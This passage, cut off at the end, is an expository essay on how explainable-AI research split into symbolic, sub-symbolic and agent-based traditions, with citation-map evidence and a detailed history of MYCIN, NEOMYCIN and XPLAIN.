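# Symbolic, sub-symbolic and agent-based explanation in AI: how the research divided and where it has been joined

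## What the three traditions mean by explaining an AI system

Explainable AI (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs and actions of AI systems understandable to people, such as engineers looking for a fault, doctors deciding whether to follow a recommendation, or bank customers who want to know why they didn't get a loan. The field developed around three kinds of system. Researchers who wrote programs out of explicit rules explained a conclusion by showing the chain of inference that led to it. Those who trained statistical models on data explained a prediction by analysing the trained model. Those who built robots and software that act on their own explained an action by the goals and beliefs behind it.

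### Symbolic systems, sub-symbolic systems and agents

A symbolic system is a program that reasons with statements a person can read, such as rules, facts and logical formulas. *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system as having a knowledge base, usually a set of rules, and an inference mechanism that draws conclusions from it. One can explain a conclusion by listing, in order, the rules the program applied to reach it.

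A sub-symbolic system stores its knowledge as learned numbers. The standard example is a neural network, which passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers in those layers, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. No single weight means "door" or "bed". What the network has learned about beds is spread over many weights, so printing them all out would not help anyone understand it.

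An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions over time to pursue goals. Robots are agents, and so are many game characters and software assistants. The definition does not specify how the system works internally.

An invented case shows how the three kinds of explanation differ. A delivery robot in a hospital has to bring blood samples to the laboratory by ten o'clock. Two corridors lead there, one short and one long. The robot's camera feeds a neural network that labels the view down each corridor "clear" or "obstructed". Hospital staff have written rules about routes. A control program stores the robot's current goal and its "beliefs", the technical term for the program's records of the current situation. One morning the robot reaches the junction and turns into the long corridor, and a nurse asks why.

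The symbolic answer is the rule that fired, meaning the rule the program applied because its conditions held: if the short corridor has an obstruction, take the long one. The sub-symbolic answer is that the network gave the label "obstructed" a score of 0.93, and that the image regions that raised the score most lie around a bed parked halfway down the short corridor. An engineer would usually show these regions as a heat map over the photograph. The agent-based answer is that the robot has the goal of delivering the samples by ten, believes that something obstructs the short corridor, and believes that the long one will still get it there on time.

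All three answers can be true of the same turn, yet each can leave out a fault that another reveals. Suppose the heat map highlights a patch of sunlight on the floor, with no bed in sight. The rule still fired and the robot did hold the belief, but the detour was a mistake, and only the analysis of the network shows its source. Now suppose there was a bed, and a porter was about to wheel it away. The robot should have waited half a minute, so the fault is in the rules, and the heat map won't reveal it. In *On The Role of Knowledge Graphs in Explainable AI*, Lecue counts this among the distinctive problems of robotics: someone has to combine explanations from planning, vision and reasoning, which may complement one another or conflict.

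### Two questions in one division

It is tempting to read the three-way division as a sorting of AI systems into three boxes. That doesn't work, because the labels answer two separate questions. "Symbolic" and "sub-symbolic" say how a system represents what it knows. "Agent" says what the system does. Crossing the two gives four combinations:

| | Answers a query or makes a prediction | Acts over time towards a goal |
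|---|---|---|
| **Symbolic** | Rule-based program for medical advice | Robot that follows a logical planner |
| **Sub-symbolic** | Image classifier | Game-playing agent trained by trial and error |

The hospital robot belongs in both rows of the right-hand column, and real agents also span both. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the newest agents, describes a progression from symbolic agents, which followed predefined rules and formal logic, through reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, to agents in which a large language model makes the decisions. Some single agents combine symbolic and sub-symbolic representations. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) describes how early language-model agents often left the planning to an external symbolic planner. One of these agents, LLM+P, combined a sub-symbolic language model with a general-purpose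 symbolic planning engine, which produced the plan.

Some authors have tried to divide agents themselves by how they represent knowledge. *Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Power Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a survey by Ali and Dornaika that separates a symbolic lineage, built on explicit planning, from a neural lineage built on language models. The same review objects that this split sometimes exaggerates how incompatible the two are, since engineers already mix them. The objection seems right. In practice, an engineer who knows only that a system is an agent can infer very little about which explanation methods will work on it, and also needs to know how the system stores its knowledge.

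The three traditions can be understood as three views of what counts as an answer to "why?", each developed by people working on one kind of AI system.

### Local and global, post-hoc and by design, faithful or not

The distinction between local and global explanations applies to all three traditions. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as the robot's choice of the long corridor this morning. A global explanation accounts for the system's behaviour as a whole, including which sights generally lead the network to report an obstruction. The nurse probably wants a local explanation, while the hospital's safety officer needs a global one to decide whether to let the robot near the emergency department.

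The other main distinction is between systems built to be readable and explanations added afterwards. A system is explainable by design if its own working form is meant for people to read. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that its decision logic must be explicit and small enough for a human to take in. A symbolic system can fail that test. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, point out that any AI system, rule-based or learned, can grow too complex to follow. A robot with forty thousand route rules, for example, would be readable only one line at a time. A post-hoc explanation comes after the fact, for a system that nobody built to be readable. The heat map is one example. Another is a stand-in model, where engineers train a small decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions) to imitate the network and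 then read the tree.

Researchers use even these basic terms inconsistently. Beaudouin and colleagues give "post hoc" as another name for local explanation, while Confalonieri and colleagues write of post-hoc explanations that may be local or global. The second usage is more useful, because a decision tree that imitates the whole network is both post hoc and global.

A stand-in model's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the model it explains. If the tree and the network give the same output for 940 of 1,000 corridor photographs, the tree's fidelity is 94%. Accuracy, by contrast, measures how often a model's output is correct. Where the network misclassifies sunlight as a bed, a tree with high fidelity should repeat the error, because it is meant to reproduce the network's outputs.

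Faithfulness is a stricter requirement than fidelity, and much of the later argument depends on it. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what actually produced the output. High fidelity doesn't guarantee this. If hospital staff put a yellow sign beside every parked bed, the network might react to the sign while the tree tests for the bed, and the two would agree on every photograph. Anyone who read the tree would misunderstand how the network works, and would discover the mistake when someone forgot to put out a sign.

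Measuring faithfulness is hard even for a single type of explanation. For heat maps, Moshkovitz and colleagues list three families of test. One scrambles the network's weights and checks whether the map changes, since a map that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learned. Another alters parts of the image and checks whether the output changes as the map predicts. The last removes the pixels the map marks as important from the training data, retrains the network and checks whether its performance drops. These tests measure different properties, so a method can pass one and fail another, and researchers then disagree about whether it is faithful.

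Not everyone wants an explanation to be as faithful as possible. Confalonieri and colleagues observe that explanations in symbolic systems usually aim to reconstruct precisely what the program did, but a lay user may be better off with a less accurate account that is easier to follow. The nurse with a trolley of samples waiting is an example of such a user.

### From expert systems to language-model agents

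Research on explanation began with the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that applied rules gathered from human specialists. The best known, the medical program MYCIN, could show a doctor which rules lay behind its advice. As rule collections grew, users could no longer follow them, and computer scientists began to study how to make the programs understandable. According to Confalonieri and colleagues, this work faded after the mid-1980s, along with interest in expert systems generally. Some of it continued into the 1990s. Beaudouin and colleagues mention a 1991 framework called Explainable Expert Systems and a 1993 paper in which Gerald Peterson argued that nobody would use neural networks in critical applications until people had reason to trust them, and that such trust required understanding their inner workings.

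Beaudouin and colleagues date the revival to 2016 and give three causes. Neural networks with many layers had become very accurate, and their developers needed tools to explain the results. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase that many lawyers and researchers read as a right to an explanation. And manufacturers of safety-critical products needed explanations to get their systems certified.

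In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, launched a four-year funding programme that did much to establish the name "explainable AI". *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, defines explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in the future. This definition requires far more than a reason for one output. To meet it, a robot would have to let the nurse predict what it will do at the next junction.

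The programme funded eleven teams to develop methods. Five worked only on data analytics, where a model picks out items of interest in masses of images and video for an intelligence analyst. Three worked only on autonomy, where a vehicle learns how to act on a mission, and three worked on both. DARPA foresaw three strategies: modifying neural networks so that they learned more explainable features, training models with a readable structure from the start, and experimenting on a black box from outside to infer an approximate readable model of it. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, supplied the psychology of explanation. Its members included William Clancey, who had worked in the early 1980s on making expert systems comprehensible. Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists the resulting papers.

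DARPA also wanted evidence from users. In the plan for the first evaluations, people would perform tasks with an explainable system that gave full, partial or no explanations, and with an ordinary system that could not produce explanations.

Gunning and Aha credit early symbolic systems with producing a trace of their inference steps, but set them aside because summarising a program's inner workings had not given users enough understanding and because the systems failed when faced with real-world complexity. The programme set out to explain only systems that learned from data, including those that controlled vehicles. Its autonomy teams worked on explaining agents that learned by trial and error, which differs from the tradition of explaining an agent's actions by its explicit goals and beliefs.

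The agent-based tradition had been growing separately, and *Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar et al., 2019) reviewed it systematically. The review separated "data-driven" XAI, which explains black-box algorithms, from "goal-driven" XAI, which builds agents and robots that can explain their behaviour to a lay user. It found 62 goal-driven papers from the preceding decade, with the yearly count rising from 2 in 2009 to 18 in 2018. It argued for treating agents separately because people readily attribute beliefs and intentions to robots. A user who gets no explanation therefore makes one up, and it may be wrong in a way that endangers someone.

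The two labels fit some systems poorly. The review classed agents that learn by trial and error as goal-driven, although their learned parts are as opaque as an image classifier. A traditional expert system that gives advice without acting fits neither label well.

Language-model agents have since made the three traditions even harder to separate. In these agents, a large language model, which is itself sub-symbolic, chooses the actions, calls other software as tools and keeps notes in plain English. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that explaining the components one by one cannot expose failures that arise from many components interacting over many steps.

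### What "explanation" and "interpretation" mean

The subfields of AI have not agreed on a vocabulary for explanation, and each has its own term. Lecue lists "justification" in knowledge representation, "debugging" in robotics and "feature importance" in machine learning. The two words they all share, "explanation" and "interpretation", cause the most trouble.

Two of the definitions nearly reverse each other. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), which follows an earlier handbook by Palacio and colleagues, uses "explanation" for the process that extracts information from a model and "interpretation" for the meaning a person gives to the result. Rosenfeld and a co-author, as summarised by Ciatto, Schumacher and colleagues in *Agent-Based Explanations in AI*, use "interpretation" for the technical step that represents a model's internal logic and "explanation" for the human goal of understanding the model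 through that representation. When software draws a heat map and a nurse makes sense of it, the first pair of definitions makes the software's part the explanation and the nurse's part the interpretation. Under the second pair, the software's part is the interpretation.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) instead distinguishes explainable from interpretable AI by type of system. Explainable AI uses a second, approximate model or a measure of variable importance to account for a black box, while interpretable AI is a "glass-box" model that developers and domain experts can understand directly. By these definitions, the heat map belongs to explainable AI and the route rules to interpretable AI, regardless of who is looking at them. Beaudouin and colleagues found in the dictionary that "explain" and "interpret" are synonyms in English, and used them that way.

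They also thought the divergences unimportant, except as a sign that no consensus exists. Practitioners seem more concerned. Most of those interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) wanted common definitions, though they disagreed on whether the two words differ. Formal definitions are also uncommon in research papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and only 11% formally defined what the explanation was supposed to achieve. The check on the model covered just 25 answers, with 88% agreement, but a 12% error rate would not close a gap of 66 points. Zhong, in *GFGE* (October 2026), still found some authors separating interpretability from explainability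 and others using the words interchangeably. A hospital that orders an "explainable" robot could therefore receive a printout of rules, a heat map or a sentence about goals, any of which would meet the specification.

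## How separate the three literatures are: evidence from citations

Researchers who build on one another's work cite one another, so a map of citations gives a rough measure of how separate the three traditions have remained. In a citation network, every paper is a point and every citation is a line between two points. Layout software treats the lines as springs that pull linked papers together. Two papers on expert systems that later papers often cite together therefore end up close to each other and far from a paper on heat maps that nobody cites with them.

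Distances on such a map depend partly on the software, so analysts also calculate modularity, which measures how cleanly a network splits into groups. Modularity is the share of links that fall inside groups minus the share expected if the links were shuffled at random, with every paper keeping the same number of links. Each group's expected share is the square of its share of all link ends. A network with two equal groups and 90% of its links inside them scores 0.9 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.4. A score of zero means the grouping is no better than chance.

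### Expert systems had heirs, but few in machine learning

Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*, drew such a map for research on explanation. They wanted a research agenda for their field, human-computer interaction, which studies how people use computers. They started with 104 papers they already knew and added 261 by searching the Scopus database for terms such as "interpretable", "scrutable" and "black box". Removing irrelevant papers left a core of 289. They found 12,412 more papers citing this core through Google Scholar.

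They marked out 28 clusters by eye and sorted these into nine communities, ranging from early AI to algorithmic fairness and the psychology of explanation. As a check, they ran an algorithm that looks for the grouping with the highest modularity. It found 33 groups with a modularity of 0.707, and the five extra groups were subdivisions of clusters they had already marked. With 33 groups, that score means at least about 74% of the links were within a group.

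That score probably overstates how divided the field is. A network of this shape is likely to contain many papers that cite only one core paper, and the links they add will almost always fall inside a group. The positions of the clusters are more informative than the score.

Abdul and colleagues place work on explaining expert systems at the root of the largest and most central part of their citation map, which also includes recommender systems (programs that suggest films or products), intelligent agents, and devices that sense their surroundings. Ideas moved easily within this region. For example, letting users ask a program "why?" began in software engineering and became common in explanations for desktop and sensor-driven systems. But the new research on interpretable machine learning was only weakly connected to the older work. Even the earlier methods for explaining trained classifiers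 were closer on the map to expert systems than to the newer research on classifiers.

Rule extraction, which turns a trained neural network into readable rules, was isolated from the recent work on interpretable machine learning, although researchers had been publishing on it since the 1990s and were still doing so, including on methods for deep networks. Abdul and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the newer researchers use different techniques and the older methods are obsolete, they are working on very different problems, or they have neglected the earlier work. They do not choose between these, but they recommend going back to the older research for methods that might still be useful.

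### Research areas that dissolve, and one that didn't

Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, worked with a larger and newer collection. They started from 5,119 papers on explainable AI and added every paper with a citation link, in either direction, to more than one of them. When they finished collecting in November 2023, they had 20,604 papers, the oldest from 1889, and 306,668 citations.

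Cunningham and Greene used an algorithm to group the papers that had appeared by each year into overlapping research areas, then matched each year's areas to earlier ones by their shared papers. They traced 435 areas, with a median size of 50 papers, and 163 of them dissolved before 2023. An area dissolves when its papers have more links to outside work than to each other, so dissolving can be a sign of success. For example, an area on regression models dissolved after 2010 because authors in many other areas were citing its papers.

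An area of research on neural networks split in two some time before 2005. The half on network architectures dispersed into applications and subfields, while the half on rule extraction kept growing and was still intact in 2020. This agrees with Abdul and colleagues, who found that rule extraction was an active but isolated specialty. But Cunningham and Greene count the same area among the foundations of the field, because it was among those that did most to connect other areas between 2000 and 2010. Both findings can be right if rule extraction was central to a small early literature and the later boom in explaining deep networks developed elsewhere.

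To measure how much recent research draws on its foundations, they divided the number of citations between two areas by the number possible. If one area has 100 papers and another has 50, there are 5,000 possible citations, so 100 actual citations give a rate of 2%. Recent areas drew only to a limited extent on the older foundations in statistics, computer science and psychology, some much less than others. Research on computer vision relied more on recently central topics. Two areas on hate speech and gender bias cited the methodological foundations less than the area on discrimination did, although all three deal with fairness.

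This is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks, because researchers in most fields cite recent papers more than old ones and often stop citing a technique once it is in the textbooks. Cunningham and Greene don't compare explainable AI with another field, such as genetics, so they can't show whether its researchers cite older work any less.

Their test for a "knowledge gap" comes closer to answering that objection because it compares actual citation rates with expected ones. They fitted a regression model that predicts the citation rate between two areas from the similarity of their papers' texts and of their citation patterns with all the other areas. If the model predicts a rate of 2% and the real rate is 0.5%, the pair has a gap. The largest gaps were between methods and possible applications, such as between counterfactual explanations (which tell people what would have had to be different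 for another result) and several areas of computer vision. Others were between applied areas on nearly the same subject, such as two on medical images.

None of the listed pairs matches expert systems or explainable robots with trained models. But the test is badly suited to finding such a gap, because it predicts citations from the similarity of the texts, and traditions with different vocabularies produce dissimilar texts. If one group writes about beliefs and intentions and the other about pixels and gradients, the model predicts few citations between them, so a lack of citations doesn't register as a gap.

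### What the maps can't show about agents

Neither team sorted its papers into symbolic, sub-symbolic and agent-based explanation, so their results can't be used to measure how often one tradition cites another. Abdul and colleagues also built their map from a core of papers that reflects the interests of human-computer interaction, and they added papers whenever a topic they expected was missing. They acknowledge that this may have biased the map. But hand-picking a topic did not guarantee that it would look connected. They included papers on how people learn to use software because they thought these might matter, and those papers still landed far from the centre.

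The problem is more serious for agents. The "intelligent agents" on the 2018 map are mostly assistants that help people make decisions or manage tasks, and the search words did not include "agent" or "robot". The 2019 review showed that research on explainable agents and robots was still small and recent, so a map finished in January 2018 could hardly have shown it as a group. Data from November 2023 could not show much about language-model agents either.

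A newer study, *Multiplex coupling* (Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano, 2026), analysed 3,488 journal articles on explainable AI from 2017 to 2025 and grouped them twice, once by the works they cite and once by their keywords. The references gave 22 groups, none for expert systems or goal-driven agents. Most formed around a technique or an application, such as heat maps for image networks, collections of decision trees, general-purpose attribution methods (which score how much each input contributed to a prediction), intrusion detection or lung cancer. Reinforcement learning appears only among the characteristic terms of a group with seven articles. The keywords produced a theme of 218 articles on language processing and large language models, but its only stable link is to the references of a group on cancer research, which doesn't suggest that the articles were about agents.

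The two groupings were almost unrelated. The correlation between sharing references and sharing keywords was 0.04, so two articles that cite the same works are hardly more likely than a random pair to share keywords. Of the 231 pairs of reference groups, 94 were close in keywords only and 9 were close in both. Some of the distance in references comes from the method, which forms the groups by their references, but the overlap in keywords does not. Aria and colleagues attribute that overlap to terms like "machine learning" and "deep learning" that nearly everyone uses. A map based on keywords alone would therefore make the field look more unified than its references show it to be.

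The missing groups are better evidence that agent research is rare among articles that call themselves explainable AI than that the two literatures ignore each other. Aria and colleagues searched titles for "explainable AI" and its variants, which leaves out researchers who call their subject "explainable agency" or "explainable planning". They also included only journal articles, although researchers in the field publish much of their work at conferences. The groups are also unstable. Before they merged the different spellings under which Scopus lists the same cited work, they got 30 groups instead of 22, and the two sets agreed at 0.09 on a scale where 1 is identical and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

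Other recent surveys of the literature support the same conclusion but add little. Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, searched abstracts as well as titles and kept 1,521 documents. The ten most cited are all surveys, general arguments about interpretability, or methods for trained models. Their search terms did not include agents or expert systems either. Matos, Lousã and Morais (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Explainable AI*, describe clusters on medical imaging, basic machine learning, security, and governance. These studies show that the research now called explainable AI is overwhelmingly sub-symbolic.

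### Different problems or different habits

The simplest explanation for the split is that the problems differ. An expert system can explain a conclusion by printing the chain of rules behind it. A neural network has no such chain, so a researcher working on image classifiers has little use for a 1980s paper on how to print one. The intended users differ as well. Abdul and colleagues found that research on recommenders, agents and sensing devices strongly emphasized trials with real users, while researchers in interpretable machine learning mostly tested their methods on standard datasets.

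Rule extraction is hard to reconcile with the view that the literatures are separate because they study different problems. It studies trained neural networks, as the sub-symbolic tradition does, yet it was isolated. A similar separation arose within neural-network research. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), mechanistic interpretability, the search for the internal steps that cause a network's behaviour, developed largely on blogs and forums, and most researchers then interpreting language-processing networks didn't know about it. Different problems can't explain that separation, which probably arose from where people published.

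Established venues also favor different kinds of work. Of the machine-learning conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 56% claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful and only 11% included a user study. User studies are more common at human-computer interaction venues. A researcher who wants to publish at both kinds of venue almost has to write two papers that cite different work.

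*Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) maps the hundred authors cited most often in 27,656 publications on AI. An algorithm divided them into two communities, one symbolic and one "connectionist", an older term for neural network research. This is the clearest citation evidence that the two camps are distinct, but it covers AI as a whole and not explanation specifically. Research on agents doesn't form its own community in the map.

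Cardon and colleagues trace the division to a dispute over what should count as AI. Between 1964 and 1974, a small circle of symbolic researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI funding from the US Air Force and ARPA, later renamed DARPA. In 1969 two of them, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, published a book showing that a one-layer neural network cannot compute "one or the other but not both". Funders then stopped supporting neural-network research, and the people who continued it worked outside AI. By 2017, when DARPA launched its explanation programme, the positions had reversed, and the programme funded work on explaining systems that learn.

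Funding alone does not explain the division, since neural networks came back when large datasets and faster computers made them work. That technical success determined which systems needed explaining, but researchers could have explained them without overlooking decades of research on what users want from an explanation, or active research on turning networks into rules. Of the three reasons Abdul and colleagues suggest, working on different problems best explains why the symbolic and sub-symbolic literatures separated, and neglect best explains why they stayed apart where their problems overlap.

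Inconsistent terminology makes the neglect easier. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Saeed and Omlin (2021) reviewed 58 papers, most of them surveys, and reported that researchers often use several names for one concept and one name for several concepts. Explainable agency appeared as a research direction in only one of the 58 papers, and rule extraction in three. A newcomer who started with the surveys would have had trouble finding out about either topic.

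Research on language-model agents uses the same terms as older research on agents, but the two literatures remain separate. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) argues that "agentic AI" is often just a new term for what researchers have long called intelligent agents, and that its popularity hides decades of work. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, make the same complaint about systems in which several language models work together. They write that the frameworks from large companies cite only machine-learning research. One of their examples is an agent that receives new data before it has finished processing the last batch. Researchers on multi-agent systems have studied this problem since the 1990s, and the standard remedies are to store the data or tell the sender to wait. Many builders of language-model systems avoid the problem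 by making the agents take turns.

La Malfa and colleagues base their case on reading the literature rather than counting citations. One of them, Michael Wooldridge, wrote some of the founding work that they think others have missed. Still, a message that arrives too early is the same problem whether the agent runs on logical rules or a language model.

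## The symbolic view: explanation as a readable chain of inference

The basic argument for symbolic explanation is that a program's own readable reasoning can explain its conclusion, so nobody has to train a second model to imitate the program or estimate which inputs mattered. Cynthia Rudin later argued on similar grounds for using readable models in high-stakes decisions.

An explanation translated directly from the rules also stays consistent with the program, because changing a rule changes the explanation. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, contrasts this approach with "canned text", sentences that a programmer writes in advance and attaches to parts of the code. Someone can later change the code and forget to update the sentences.

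Scott, Clancey and colleagues worked on the explanation facility of MYCIN, the medical expert system. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, they write that an explanation can consist of simply printing the rules, provided the rules adequately show why the program acted. MYCIN's rules met that condition for some questions but not others.

### How MYCIN reached and explained a conclusion

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which drugs to give. It had about 200 rules in 1975 and eventually about 500. Each rule linked some conditions to a conclusion, usually with a number for the strength of the link. Three invented rules, with no medical value, are enough to show how it worked:

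- Rule 1: If the patient has serious burns and the organism belongs to family F, then the organism is X (0.7).
- Rule 2: If the organism is rod-shaped, then it belongs to family F (0.8).
- Rule 3: If the patient caught the infection in hospital, then the organism is X (0.4).

MYCIN used backward chaining, starting from a goal and looking for rules that could settle it. Suppose the goal is to identify the organism. Rules 1 and 3 are both relevant, and the program tries Rule 1 first. Rule 1 requires that the patient have burns. No rule can settle that, so the program displays a question and the doctor answers yes. The next condition is the organism's family. Rule 2 can settle that, so finding the family becomes a subgoal. Rule 2 needs the organism's shape, which no rule supplies, so the program displays a question about whether the organism is rod-shaped.

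If the doctor wonders why the shape matters, they can type WHY. The reply gives the goal one level up and the rule that connects it to the question. The shape will help determine the family, because rod-shaped organisms belong to family F (Rule 2). Typing WHY again moves up another level, where the family will help identify the organism. The patient is already known to have burns, so if the organism also belongs to family F, there is evidence that it is X (Rule 1). Like this reply, MYCIN's replies separated the conditions it had already established from those still open.

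HOW goes down the chain instead. If the doctor asks how the program established the family, the answer is Rule 2. If the doctor then asks how it established the shape, the answer in the real program was "You said so", followed by the question number. Every chain therefore ended in something the user had typed or a rule a specialist had supplied.

To answer these questions, MYCIN kept a record that Scott and colleagues call the history tree. Each point in the tree was a goal, stored with the questions the program had displayed and the rules it had tried. If a rule failed, the tree recorded which condition had failed, so users could ask about things that hadn't happened. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reproduces a session in which the user asks whether the program considered steroids. The reply names a rule that could have used this information and adds that the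 patient was already known not to have received steroids. Two more questions take the user back to an answer about the patient's general resistance to infection.

MYCIN had a simple way of translating its rules into English. All the rules were built from a library of 60 basic functions, each with a sentence template containing blanks. MYCIN could therefore translate a new rule made from these functions without anyone writing a description of it.

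The templates covered the rules but not the interpreter, the part of the program that chose which rules to try and when. Scott and colleagues built their own knowledge of the interpreter into small routines, each of which answered one type of question, rather than trying to have MYCIN read the interpreter's code. So MYCIN's explanations matched its rules by construction, but they matched the interpreter only as long as the programmers kept those routines up to date.

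### What the certainty numbers meant

MYCIN attached a certainty factor to each conclusion, from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). It calculated this factor by multiplying the strength of the rule by the certainty of the rule's least certain condition. If the doctor is sure that the organism is rod-shaped, Rule 2 gives family F a certainty of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The burns are certain too, so the family is the least certain condition in Rule 1, and organism X gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

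If the patient also caught the infection in hospital, Rule 3 supports X with a certainty of 0.4. MYCIN combined two positive certainties a and b as a + b(1 − a), which gives 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.736. The second rule closes 40% of the gap between 0.56 and complete certainty. Applying the rules in the opposite order gives the same result.

A doctor could check this arithmetic by hand, but would find it much harder to interpret the numbers. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in the MYCIN team's account of the project, most certainty factors combined the probability of a diagnosis with the seriousness of missing it. For example, the rule for burned patients favoured *Pseudomonas* partly because this bacterium often causes fatal infections and resists most common antibiotics. A doctor reading the rule could not tell how much of the number reflected probability and how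 much reflected danger.

The combining formula also had problems. Weak evidence added up quickly. Ten rules that each contributed only 0.2 produced a certainty of 0.89. In the early version, one strong piece of contrary evidence could also cancel almost any amount of support. A single contrary rule at 0.8 lowered a diagnosis from 0.999 to 0.199, just under the 0.2 that MYCIN required to treat something as known. The developers changed the formula in about 1977, and the same evidence then gave about 0.99.

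*Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* shows that the original definition of certainty factors was inconsistent with the functions that combined them. It also shows that combining evidence with these functions requires the pieces of evidence to be independent given the true diagnosis. The invented rules probably violate this requirement. People with serious burns tend to be in hospital, so Rules 1 and 3 partly count the same fact twice. MYCIN's explanation would list both rules correctly but would not show the overlap.

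A trace can therefore be faithful to a calculation that is not well founded. Still, critics could find these faults because they could read the rules and the formula. The developers were also less worried about the faults than one might expect, because MYCIN's advice was excellent in practice.

### What the rules left out

Clancey found a deeper problem when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. He was surprised by how little the explanation facility could help a student. In a critique first published in 1983, he argued that the rules recorded specialists' conclusions but omitted much of the justification for them.

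One MYCIN rule advised against giving tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight, because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. The rule did not contain this reason, so MYCIN's explanations could not include it. A doctor who knows the reason also knows to break the rule when the infection could kill the child, since stained teeth then matter less.

The rules also hid the diagnostic strategy. One rule checked, in order, that the infection was meningitis, that it was bacterial, and that the patient was over 17 before it checked for alcoholism. The order of conditions joined by "and" makes no logical difference, but in MYCIN it determined the order of the questions. The age condition was there to stop the program from asking about a child's drinking, but nothing distinguished it from medical evidence. The program tried competing rules in numerical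 order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so sometimes the only true explanation for asking about alcohol before steroids was that someone had entered one rule before the other.

Clancey lists a third kind of missing knowledge, the categories that organise the subject. For example, MYCIN's rules did not include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

These omissions weaken the case for symbolic explanation in different ways. The facts about teeth were part of the specialist's thinking, but MYCIN did not use them, so leaving them out did not make its trace unfaithful. The tetracycline rule shows that a complete account of a program's reasoning may still fail to justify the result. The order of the questions, however, did affect what the program did, so a trace that left out the reason for the order was incomplete even as a description.

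Asking the specialists for the missing reasons would not have been enough. When Clancey and his colleagues asked doctors to justify rules they followed, the doctors very often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. They had stopped going through the intermediate steps because these were the same in every case. It is also unclear where a justification should stop, since explaining the tetracycline rule soon involves chemical bonding.

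Clancey's answer is to stop explaining at an idea the listener already knows. Most people are satisfied once they hear that tetracycline stains teeth, because they already know why black teeth are undesirable. He applies the same approach to a rule that links a low white blood cell count to *E. coli* and two other bacteria. A low count is a sign of weakened immunity, which makes people prone to infection by organisms that normally live in the body, including these three. The explanation moves up from the measurement to a general idea about infection and then back down to particular bacteria.

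### NEOMYCIN and the explicit strategy

To supply the missing strategy, Clancey and Letsinger reorganised MYCIN's knowledge into a new system, *NEOMYCIN*, which separates the medical facts from the diagnostic procedure. They wrote the procedure as metarules, which are rules for choosing the next line of reasoning. One metarule is, roughly, "if the current hypothesis has unusual causes, investigate them". When the hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up the causes labelled "unusual" and finds three groups of bacteria to investigate.

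Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983), in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, used these metarules to generate explanations. By then NEOMYCIN had 74 of them, organised into 30 tasks, and none mentioned medicine. In a sample session, the program displays a question about the severity of a patient's headache, and the user types WHY. The reply is that the program is trying to characterise the information it has just received, and that severity is a characteristic of headaches. Typing WHY again gives the larger task of considering every new finding thoroughly. The user can also request an abstract version of the reply that doesn't mention headaches, which is useful to a student learning the method to apply it to other patients.

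This fixes the problem with question order. When NEOMYCIN displays a question about recent hospital stays, the explanation is that the program is completing its picture of the patient with general questions about medical history. That is an actual reason for the question's place in the sequence, because the same metarule produced both the question and the explanation.

In trials, Hasling and colleagues found that explanations of strategy were of little use to users who did not already understand the medical concepts. NEOMYCIN also could not properly explain any step that remained in ordinary program code, so they had to rewrite two low-level functions, one for acquiring new data and one for applying rules, as tasks and metarules. A symbolic system can explain only what its builders have written in a readable form, and NEOMYCIN's builders had not yet written down why the metarules themselves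 were sound.

### XPLAIN and the reasons behind the code

Swartout set out to supply the missing medical reasons. His test case was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that adjusted doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slight excess. In spring 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. Some asked how it calculated something, which the program could answer by translating its code. Others asked for a justification, such as why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose, which it could not give.

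The translated code was also cluttered. In one example, the program explains how it dealt with a thyroid condition by saying that it added the condition to one list, removed it from another and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Most of this is bookkeeping, and the explanation never plainly states that the program will lower the dose.

Swartout compares the program to a cake recipe. A cook can follow the recipe successfully without knowing why it includes baking powder, and a computer can run a program without any record of why the programmer wrote each step. His system XPLAIN kept that record by generating the program automatically from written knowledge:

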